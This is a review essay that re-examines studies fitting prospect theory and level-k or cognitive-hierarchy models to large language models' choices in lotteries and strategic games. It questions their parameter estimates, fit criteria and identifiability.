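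Wang and colleagues quote human values of σ = 0.670, λ = 2.630 and γ = 0.685 from a 2010 study by Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen, whose lottery pairs they also reuse. With this γ, a 10% chance counts as 17% and a 90% chance as 77%. In one of the pairs, option K is an even chance of winning $1 or losing $4, and U is an even chance of winning $30 or losing $16. On average, K loses $1.50 and U gains $7.

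The weight of an even chance is w(0.5) = 0.4522, and the values of the two options are:

U: 0.4522 × (30^0.67 − 2.63 × 16^0.67) = 0.4522 × (9.765 − 16.855) ≈ −3.21

K: 0.4522 × (1^0.67 − 2.63 × 4^0.67) = 0.4522 × (1 − 6.658) ≈ −2.56

K's subjective value is 0.65 higher than the other lottery's. Wang and colleagues convert this difference into a probability with the softmax rule, with the inverse temperature β fixed at 1, which gives K a 66% chance of being chosen. Without loss aversion (λ = 1), that chance would be 10%.

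Probability weighting matters more in pairs with a small chance of a large prize. Suppose K pays $40 with probability 0.3 and otherwise $10, while U pays $150 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $5. Their average payoffs are $19 and $19.50. With the human parameters, prospect theory predicts that U is chosen 58% of the time. Setting γ to 1, which removes probability weighting, lowers this to 21%.

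### Thirty-five lottery pairs

Wang and colleagues gave seven LLMs all 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each. In 28 of the pairs, every prize is a gain. The other seven pairs mix gains and losses, and only those provide evidence about λ, the loss-aversion parameter.

The researchers called a fit unreliable if its mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the observed and predicted shares of K choices, exceeded 0.20. They also required a pseudo-R² of at least 0.10.

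| Agent | σ | λ | γ | MAE | Pseudo-R² | Meets both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Tanaka and colleagues) | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 | no |
| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 | no |
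| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 | yes |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.447 | 4.000 | 2.888 | 0.115 | 0.206 | yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 | 0.134 | 0.225 | yes |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B fail on both counts, yet their parameter estimates look precise. The 95% interval for Llama's σ runs only from 0.578 to 0.592, although the fitted model's predictions are off by 33 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues calculated the intervals by simulating choices from the fitted model and refitting it, so the intervals assume that the model is right. A narrow interval therefore reflects the large number of choices and doesn't measure how well prospect theory describes them.

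Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest error and meets both criteria. Its λ of 0.010 is a boundary estimate, since the researchers evidently restricted λ to between 0.010 and 4.000. Taken literally, this value would mean that a loss has a hundredth of the weight of an equal gain in the model's choices. GPT-5-mini also meets both criteria, with λ at the upper limit of 4.000.

The published estimates show how prospect theory can fit Qwen2.5-7B's choices so well with such a strange parameter (the calculations in the rest of this subsection are not from the paper). With a γ of 3.645, the fitted model treats a 30% chance as about 2% and an even chance as 13%. In the first 14 pairs, U offers a 10% chance of a prize that rises from $68 to $1,700, yet the fitted model predicts a 67% probability of choosing K in every pair. Its average error is under five percentage points, so Qwen2.5-7B's choices must also have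 changed little as the prize grew. Prospect theory can reproduce this behaviour with an extreme γ, but the result hardly describes an attitude to risk.

With the same γ, λ has little effect on the predicted choices. In the pair worked out above, raising λ from 0.010 to the human value of 2.63 moves the predicted share of K choices only from 39% to 52%. The data therefore provide very little evidence about how Qwen2.5-7B treats losses.

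The pseudo-R² criterion is also flawed because it partly measures how decisive an LLM is. If an LLM picked K in 70% of the trials for every pair, a model that predicted exactly 70% would have an MAE of 0 but a pseudo-R² of only 0.12. An LLM that chose a little more randomly would fail the criterion even if the model predicted its choice rates perfectly.

Fixing β at 1 also affects σ. Under this rule a risk-neutral agent would almost never choose at random. In the first pair, where K is worth $19 on average and U $11.30, it would pick K 99.95% of the time. An LLM that values money linearly but answers inconsistently can only fit the rule with a lower σ, which shrinks all the differences in value. The σ of all seven LLMs lies between 0.43 and 0.60, and some of that apparent risk aversion may be noise. (Wang and colleagues call it slightly weaker than people's. A σ below the human 0.670 would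 mean that it is stronger.)

### Limits on reasoning

Wang and colleagues prevented the LLMs from working out the best answer. They told the open-weight LLMs to output only a label, without reasoning, and limited replies to eight tokens. They let GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash think step by step but not calculate expected values. They wanted to copy experiments in which people give quick, intuitive answers, and they acknowledge that the restrictions may artificially limit what the LLMs can do. The estimates describe LLMs under these instructions, and people would use an LLM for a financial decision under quite different conditions.

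### Words in place of numbers

People often express probabilities in words, so Wang and colleagues also tested LLMs with words like "likely" or "doubtful" in place of percentages. They first measured what 14 such expressions meant to each LLM. Option K offered a 5% to 95% chance of winning $100, and option U described the chance of winning the same prize in words. They took the percentage at which the LLM chose the two options equally often as the numerical meaning of the words.

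The probabilities assigned to the same expression varied widely. People in an earlier study put "likely" at 80%, while the LLMs' figures were 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, 50% for GPT-5-mini, 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues report that the LLMs ranked the expressions by strength in broadly the same order, but Qwen2.5-7B is a clear exception, since it assigned a higher probability to "unlikely" (20%) than to "likely".

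They then replaced the numbers in the lotteries with pairs of expressions, chosen separately for each LLM and rescaled to add up to 100%. The published results for this stage cover the five open-weight LLMs. These are the figures with words in both options:

| LLM | λ, numbers | λ, words | MAE, numbers | MAE, words | Pseudo-R², numbers | Pseudo-R², words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.155 | 0.092 | 0.335 |
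| Mistral-7B | 0.570 | 0.267 | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.010 | 4.000 | 0.047 | 0.157 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.909 | 2.531 | 0.257 | 0.157 | 0.067 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.213 | 1.815 | 0.161 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.088 |

The estimate of λ for Qwen2.5-7B jumped from one end of its permitted range (0.010 to 4.000) to the other. When words appeared only in option U, the 95% interval for λ covered that whole range, and prospect theory predicted the model's choices no better than guessing.

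By the researchers' own criteria, four of the five LLMs fit prospect theory in only one of the two formats. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B passed with words but failed with numbers, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B passed with numbers but failed with words. These results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that larger LLMs behave more as prospect theory predicts, since the 14B version of Qwen2.5 failed with numbers and the 32B version failed with words.

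Some of the change may come from the odds rather than the wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, "very unlikely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but the meanings measured for that model rescale to 26% and 74%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the expressions listed as replacing 10% and 90% rescale to 32% and 68%. The researchers used the rescaled values in the fit, so the parameters should have stayed the same if prospect theory were right. But the LLMs were no longer choosing between the same lotteries. Some of the new lotteries must also have read oddly. In Llama's version, "likely" stands for 30% and "almost certain" for 70%, although only one of the two outcomes can happen.

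Wang and colleagues had no matched human group for the wording test, and they do not claim that the effect is peculiar to LLMs.

### Described and experienced lotteries

People also choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik looked for a similar gap in 20 LLMs in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, with 360 people in the United States answering the same kinds of question. They used three pairs of lotteries:

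| Option A | Option B | Average payout, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 with probability 0.33 | $96 with probability 0.34 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| $5,000 with probability 0.80 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| $7 with probability 0.10 | $4 with probability 0.20 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Each pair also came in a version with losses instead of gains. The prompt either stated the prizes and probabilities (the described condition) or listed 20 or 100 past payouts from each option (the history condition). The LLMs only read these histories, whereas in the bandit tasks they had produced them by their own choices.

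The frontier LLMs fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payout. For the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlation was below 0.5. Neither group resembled people much. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human sample, with a correlation of 0.42.

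Every frontier LLM chose less like a payout maximiser and closer to the human pattern when lotteries were presented as histories instead of descriptions. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising when they saw histories.

Comparing versions of the same open-weight LLM that were trained differently may help explain why conversational and reasoning models behave differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct belongs with the conversational models, while a related version trained for mathematics belongs with the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues found the same split in the Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B families, and they suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference.

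They then fitted a version of prospect theory with four parameters. Two of them, σ and γ, have the same meaning as before. The other two replace λ and are inverse temperatures, one for gains and one for losses. The researchers used the ratio of the loss value to the gain value as a измерure of loss aversion. They restricted all four parameters to between 0.01 and 1,000. The last two columns give the correlation between predicted and observed choice rates on held-out data.

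| Agent | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses | Correlation, described | Correlation, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1000 | 802 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
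| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The parameter values are for described lotteries. The human β of 0.01 for losses should be interpreted cautiously because Ge and colleagues treated the 360 people as one population. Firm but opposite preferences can cancel out when choices are pooled, as happened across DeepSeek's runs in the planet task.

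The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models' choices. Prospect theory has no term for order, which may explain why it fit these models less well.

### Why a β can reach 1,000

GPT-5.1 has both an almost perfect correlation and a β at the upper limit because its choices hardly vary, like those of the shopping agent that picked the better-rated product every time.

The limit on β is as high as 1,000 because the differences in value are tiny. The following calculation is not in the paper and assumes that the paper's scaling step divides the payouts in each pair by the largest one. With GPT-5.1's σ of 0.87 and γ of 0.81, option A's value is then 0.004 higher than option B's in the first two pairs and 0.005 lower in the third. With a β of 100, the model would predict choices close to 60/40. With a β of 1,000, it would predict A at least 97% of the time in the first two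 pairs and B more than 99% of the time in the third, which is what a payout maximiser would choose.

Very different values of σ and γ predict the same choices. With σ at 1.33 and γ at 1.16, prospect theory again predicts A in the first two pairs and B in the third, each with a probability above 99%. GPT-5.1's answers are therefore compatible with both mild risk aversion (σ = 0.87) and risk seeking (σ = 1.33). This explains why the paper's estimate of GPT-5.1's σ, 0.87, lies outside its own 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35.

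Repeating the same questions more times would not help. Prospect theory does not account for the order of the options or the request for an explanation, so the described lotteries provide only six distinct situations (three pairs, each with gains and with losses) for estimating its four parameters.

Ge and colleagues also fitted the standard version of prospect theory, which has one β and a λ. They prefer the version with two βs because λ and β cannot be separated in lotteries that contain only losses, where λ multiplies every value and the predictions depend only on β × λ. But the gain questions determine β, so the loss questions can then determine λ. Because every lottery here is all gains or all losses, the two versions are the same model, with the β for losses equal to β × λ, and they can differ only because of the limits on the parameters.

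The two fits should therefore agree, but they often don't. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with described lotteries, γ is 0.75 in the first version and 3.59 in the second. The second fits noticeably better, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.64. Its solution corresponds to βs of 8 and 6.4, well within the limits of the first version, so the first version's parameter search probably missed it. For people, σ drops from 0.87 to 0.04 between the versions while the mean squared error stays at 0.004, so the data may be too sparse to distinguish the two fits.

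Ge and colleagues warn about identifiability and boundary estimates, and they advise readers to rely on broad qualitative comparisons. This problem doesn't affect the split between reasoning and conversational models, which appears directly in the choices. The claim that people and LLMs have similar risk preferences is much weaker because it depends on the fitted σ and γ. For the reasoning models, it isn't clear that prospect theory adds anything, since always choosing the lottery with the higher average payout predicts most of their choices with no fitted parameters.

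### Stories that change the choice

Payne (2025) reports in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* that prospect theory often predicts LLMs' choices. He fitted no parameters and tested a single prediction, that agents take more risk when they face losses. He gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended thinking) short stories, each in a gain version and a loss version. The LLM always chose between a guaranteed 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value.

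| Story | Choice | Share in loss version | Share in gain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | riskiest option | 85.6% | 0.8% |
| Border dispute | middle option | 74.8% | 32.5% |
| Border dispute, in French | middle option | 68.8% | 56.7% |
| Business merger | middle option | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| Career change | safe option | 87.2% | 41.6% |

The championship game and the border dispute follow the prediction, the merger shows almost no effect, and the career story reverses it. Prospect theory can't explain this variation by itself, because the numbers are the same in every story and so its predictions are too. With the human parameters above, the certain option is worth 0.63 in the gain version and the two gambles are worth 0.45 and 0.47. In the loss version, if two points are at stake, the riskiest option is the least bad.

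The two versions of a story also describe different situations. In the championship game story, the teams are level with two minutes left in the gain version, while the coach's team is 15 points behind in the loss version. GPT-4o explained its all-out attack as the only realistic way back into the game, which is sensible for any coach who wants to win, whether or not the coach gives losses more weight than gains. A clean test of framing would describe the same situation in both versions and change only the wording.

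Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 a purely mathematical version. o3 gave indifference as its answer in all 200 trials, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When the prompt forced a choice, both models always chose the certain option, in both the gain and loss versions. Payne concludes that the framing effects come from language. This is plausible, but the o3 reasoning that Payne quotes treats value as linear in points, apparently because the problem defined it that way, in which case indifference was the correct answer.

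### Neither theory for Gemma

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) reports a negative result for Gemma-2-9B. Each gamble had three possible prizes, $0, $50 and $100. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every gamble can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Gemma-2-9B chose between two gambles, the researchers replaced the rejected one with a new random gamble, and they repeated this for 3,000 choices. The chosen gambles cluster in the parts of the triangle that the model prefers, giving a map of its preferences.

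Expected utility is a weighted sum of the three probabilities, so it predicts that the lines joining equally attractive gambles on this map are straight and parallel. In cumulative prospect theory, the later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, the lines fan out. According to Zhu and colleagues, neither pattern matches Gemma-2-9B's map, even qualitatively.

They compared the maps by eye and used preset parameter values for prospect theory, so other values might have come closer. The gambles also contained no losses, so the study could not test for loss aversion or the framing effect that Payne looked for.

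### Task or model?

Payne's findings don't directly contradict those of Zhu and colleagues, because an LLM could take more risks when a story describes it as losing and still weigh probabilities in a way that fits neither theory.

Changing the task can reverse a result even when the LLM stays the same. GPT-4o and o3 showed framing effects in most of the stories but none in the mathematical version. Translating the border dispute into French cut the difference between its two versions from 42 percentage points to 12. Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about four LLMs when they replaced numbers with words. Zhu and colleagues also got a different preference map for Gemma-2-9B when they asked the model to name a price for each gamble instead of choosing between two.

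The choice of LLM also matters, but how much depends on the task. Ge and colleagues found a sharp divide between reasoning and conversational models, while Payne found no systematic difference between LLMs that reason at length and those that don't. The findings probably differ because Ge and colleagues' options have different average payouts, so an LLM can find the best one by doing the arithmetic. In Payne's stories the averages are equal, so arithmetic doesn't identify a better option. o3 calculated the averages in about 85% of its decisions in the military stories, but the framing still affected its choices.

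Fitted parameters can be compared across studies for only two LLMs. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, Wang and colleagues estimated λ at 1.50, and Ge and colleagues' standard version gives 1.58 with described lotteries. These estimates are encouragingly close, but Ge and colleagues' estimate falls to 0.91 with histories. For Qwen2.5-7B, both studies give an extreme γ (3.65 and 3.59), but their estimates of λ differ widely (0.01 and 0.80). The model's strange treatment of probabilities therefore seems to carry over from one set of described lotteries to another, but its attitude to losses remains unknown.

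## Depth-of-reasoning models in one-shot games

In a game, unlike a lottery, an agent's payout depends on what another player chooses, so a behavioural model of the agent has to include what the agent expects its opponent to do. A one-shot game has no past play to learn from, so the agent has to form this expectation by reasoning about the opponent. Level-k models describe this reasoning by its number of steps.

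### Levels, hierarchies and errors

A level-0 player ignores the opponent and either picks at random or takes whichever option looks best in isolation. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is at level 0 and makes the best response, the choice with the highest payoff against such an opponent. A level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

The usual example is a guessing game called the beauty contest. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level 1 player guesses 33.3, level 2 guesses 22.2 and level 3 guesses 14.8. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own guess. In a 1995 experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel, people's first guesses averaged about 37.

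In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, a player expects opponents from all lower levels, not just the level immediately below, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their guesses would average 40, so the player guesses 26.7, instead of the 22.2 that would follow if all the others were at level 1. The level inferred from a guess therefore depends on the model used.

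Both models attribute departures from equilibrium to mistaken beliefs about the opponent, whereas quantal response attributes them to errors in choosing. The agent applies the softmax rule to the expected payoffs of its options, so it errs more often when the options are close in expected payoff. With an inverse temperature β of 0.5, it picks the worse of two options 38% of the time if the difference is one point, and less than 1% of the time if it is ten. In a quantal response equilibrium, players also anticipate each other's errors correctly, so the model has no levels of reasoning. A quantal level-k model combines mistaken beliefs with errors in choosing, and has both a level and a β to estimate.

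### What a single game can reveal

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, so players at every level from 1 upward defect, and even a thousand defections cannot help distinguish a level 1 player from a level 7 player.

Allowing for errors does not help identify an agent's level. An agent that defects in 90% of games could be a level-1 player with a β of 1.46 or a level-2 player with a β of 2.11 (if it assumes that its opponent has the same β). No combination of level and β predicts cooperation in more than half of the games, so an agent that always cooperated, whatever its reason, would get a fitted level of 0.

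In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) require a game's levels to be distinguishable up to some depth K, meaning that no two levels from 0 to K choose the same action. A negotiation game from earlier LLM research does not meet this condition. Two players claim items from a shared pool, and the best response to any claim is to take everything that is left. If level 0 claims some bundle, level 1 claims the rest, and level 2 claims the same bundle as level 0.

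### Games that separate ten levels

In their August 2026 study, Zhang and Sarkar built one new game and altered three known ones to meet the condition:

| Game | Rules | Choices of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | Name a number from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent or 8 for exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12 and pay the bid, win or lose; a tie pays 6 each | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
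| Nash demand game | Demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20; if the demands add up to more, the lower one earns 80% and the other nothing | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring name 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for exactly 7 above the right one | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

In the first three games, an LLM could work out one step and then keep adding or subtracting the same amount. The ring game can reveal this shortcut because it leads to a lower score there. When both neighbours choose 11, subtracting 3 again gives 8, which earns 18 points including the bonus, while choosing 18 earns 21.

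The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents from level 0 to level 9, so the correct depth ran from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt gave the opponent's level. In the other, the LLM could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, generated with a quantal response rule. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct choices, first for the condition that gave the level and then for the least noisy histories.

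| LLM | Modified 11–20 | Auction | Nash demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When told the opponent's level, Qwen and DeepSeek mostly matched the target depth, even at the deepest levels, while Gemma began to fail at depths 9 and 10. Beyond depth 4, Sonnet consistently played one level too low. The best responses in its written reasoning were correct, but there was one too few. The prompt's wording may be the cause, because it described opponents up to level 3 in ordinary sentences and named the level from 4 upward, so the wording changed where Sonnet's errors began. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that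 their design can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth.

They also checked whether the LLMs' written reasoning matched their actions. Another LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted each LLM's stated prediction of its opponent's choice. When the opponent's level was stated, the depth implied by that prediction and the depth of the actual choice were almost identical throughout. When the LLMs were given histories, the two differed at the lowest and highest depths. Against level-0 opponents, the LLMs identified the opponent correctly but played several steps too deep. At depth 10 in the modified 11–20 game, they identified the opponent almost exactly, yet in 64 of 80 trials they chose 70, the level-0 number.

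Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring an opponent's level from its past play sharply reduces accuracy. Part of the drop probably comes from the scoring, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. They defined the correct answer as the best reply to an opponent that never errs, but the opponents in the histories did err, and more often when an error reduced their payoff only slightly. In the least noisy setting, a level-1 opponent picks 68 about 96% of the time in the modified 11–20 game, but picks 19 only 41% of the time in the Nash demand game, because 18 and 17 yield nearly the same payoff. An LLM that maximised its payoff against those frequencies would demand 15, but only 18 would be scored as correct. In the auction, the most profitable bid against a level-1 opponent is 3, while the "correct" one is 2. This closely fits the results, in which 78% to 90% of choices in the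 auction were within one level of the target, compared with at most 6% in the Nash demand game.

The results from prompts that specify a level are more reliable, but they measure how deeply an LLM can reason when told to reach a certain depth. Most fitted levels are meant to describe how deeply it reasons without that instruction.

### Is a fitted level stable?

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated the unprompted reasoning levels of six LLMs of the GPT-4o generation in 15 games with two or three options per player. Under a level-k model, the average level ranged from 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1.13 for Llama-3.1-70B. Under a Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, it ranged from 0.44 for Qwen-max to 1.25 for GPT-4o, and Llama fell from first to third.

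Liu and colleagues call their framework robust because each LLM's level hardly varied between opponents. This does not show that levels are stable across games. Even the consistency between opponents was almost guaranteed in the baseline condition, because the prompt contained the payoffs and the round number but nothing about the opponent. Changes to the prompt had large effects. Adding the history of earlier rounds raised DeepSeek-V3's average level from 0.66 to 1.46, and letting Llama consult an advisor of the same model type lowered its level from 1.13 to 0.54.

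The analysis stopped at level 3 because adding another level barely improved the fit. Small games would produce this result however deeply an LLM reasoned. When each player has only two options, as in the prisoner's dilemma, which was among the 15 games, at least two of levels 1, 2 and 3 must favour the same option.

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had 22 LLMs play 13 games 30 times each and estimated τ, the average level of reasoning, separately for each game. Their model combines the cognitive hierarchy with quantal response. A second parameter, payoff sensitivity, is supposed to account for differences between games, so that τ measures only depth of reasoning.

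| LLM | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed-motive | Sequential | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 2.85 | 3.98 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.52 | 3.08 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.13 | 3.39 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 3.59 |

The first three columns show the baseline version of each type of game. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that GPT-o1 reasons nearly five steps deep in one game and hardly at all in another. Mixed-motive games include the prisoner's dilemma, so GPT-o1's τ of 0.14 there could mean either that it chose almost at random or that it cooperated.

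High values of τ are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect consistency more than depth of reasoning. Seven LLMs have the same τ of 4.225 in at least one of two coordination games with incomplete information. Jia and colleagues explain that several LLMs can tie for the lead when they consistently choose the optimal strategy. In their model, the share of players at level 0, who choose at random, is e^(−τ), which is only 1.5% when τ is 4.225.

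The two parameters also can't be estimated separately in some of these games. In a symmetric game with two options, the data amount to one number, the share of choices for the first option. If an LLM defected in 90% of prisoner's dilemmas, τ could be 1.6 with no errors above level 0, or 3 with some errors. Some of the variation across games may come from this trade-off, so the table is better evidence against treating τ as a fixed trait of an LLM than it is for any particular depth of reasoning.

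### A study of fixed levels

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026) proposes that an LLM has a fixed reasoning level, which it retrieves according to the type of game. The study tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of settings. The models played the guessing game and a ten-round public goods game, in which each of four players divides 20 tokens per round between themselves and a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player.

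| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| H1: depth rises with model size | Guesses fell with size at middling temperatures, except for the 3B and 32B models |
| H2: the level stays fixed during a game | Average contributions rose slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round; people's fell by 0.91 |
| H3: the LLM responds to the type of game, not its details | The 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but almost never cut its contribution in a known last round |
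| H4: training to follow instructions raises the opening level | Instruction-tuned versions contributed more in round 1 |
| H5: sampling temperature adds spread around one level | Higher temperature widened the spread, but no setting reproduced the human distribution |
| H6: storing the weights at lower precision has no systematic effect | No average effect, but the 3B model guessed 0.91 at four-bit precision and 44.5 at eight-bit |

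Teo considers H2 and H3 confirmed and H1 confirmed up to 14B. The guessing-game evidence for H1 is thin. Removing the two exceptions leaves four models, and the reported p-value of 0.042 is the lowest possible with four models, even when they are in perfect order. The 32B model guessed 44.4 at every temperature. This guess lies between level 0 and level 1 if a player starts from the average guess, but it is level 2 if the player starts from the highest possible guess, because two-thirds of two-thirds of 100 is 44.4.

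For the public goods game, Teo measures depth by the slope of an LLM's contribution against the others' average. The slope rose with model size, reaching 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32B model, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. But a player loses 0.6 on each token contributed, whatever the others do, so a self-interested player at level 1 or above gives nothing. Following the others' average is a sign of reciprocity, which level-k reasoning does not model. H4 has a similar problem, because a higher opening contribution is further from the equilibrium of zero.

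The evidence that these LLMs did not imitate the decline in human contributions is much stronger, because it comes directly from the LLMs' own contributions. It is less clear whether they retrieved a level, because an LLM that ignores the last round may have failed to reason backwards from it or may favour cooperation. Teo accepts that the label describes behaviour and not internal computation, and notes that larger LLMs in another benchmark did defect in the last round.

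LLMs used in place of human subjects can give guesses that vary too little. People's guesses are spread out because different people reason to different depths, whereas copies of one LLM cluster around one or two numbers. Raising the temperature scatters guesses around those same numbers but adds no new depths of reasoning. Mixing differently configured LLMs worked better, raising the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

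### Recall, computation and prediction

An LLM's level may not reflect step-by-step reasoning. In an earlier theoretical paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo argues that LLMs reproduce the solutions of well-known games from textbooks and papers in their training data. People usually stop after one or two steps because their working memory, attention and time are limited. Reasoning models do compute, but their limit depends on their computing budget and the length of text they can handle. An LLM and a person with the same fitted level would then respond differently to an unfamiliar game or to more time to think.

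There is good evidence that recall of familiar games affects how well LLMs play. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that an LLM that recognised familiar games solved 34% of unnamed zero-sum games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Training on games with two or three options raised its success on unseen games with five to seven options from 2% to 61%.

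*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs of familiar games so that a player giving the answer remembered from the standard version would lose points. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. When the refusing player instead got 40 points, a player maximising its payoff would have refused any offer below 40. Of twelve open-weight LLMs, only the one with reasoning training moved its minimum acceptable offer to 40.

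The token limit can also distort a model's measured level of reasoning. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that reasoning models may use up their tokens on hidden deliberation without any visible sign. A low measured level could then reflect the limit the experimenter set.

Recall can't easily explain the LLMs' correct answers in the ring game, because Zhang and Sarkar invented the game and extending its obvious pattern gives wrong answers. But the prompts explained what a level of reasoning was, so the LLMs had a procedure to follow. The results show that these LLMs can carry out the recursion when it is described to them, but leave open whether they would do so without that description.

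A defender of level-k models can also reply that a fitted level only has to predict choices, however those choices are produced. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, take this view of their own fits. They used all 144 two-player games in which each player has two options and ranks the four outcomes without ties. A single game can't separate many levels, but the full set can. For example, if an option is the best reply to a random opponent but the worse reply to a level-1 opponent, a level-1 player takes it and a level-2 player avoids it. The fitted level was near 1 for people, two versions of Qwen2.5 and one version of Llama-3.1, and 2.07 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS.

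Ferraz and colleagues stress that GPT-OSS's choices resemble those of a higher-level player, which doesn't show that it reasons more deeply inside. Their recordings of the networks' activity support this caution. The LLM's own incentive was detectable in all four networks, but the opponent's was not detectable above chance in any, although a level-2 player has to take it into account. (They recorded GPT-OSS only after it had finished reasoning, so the information may have been present earlier.)

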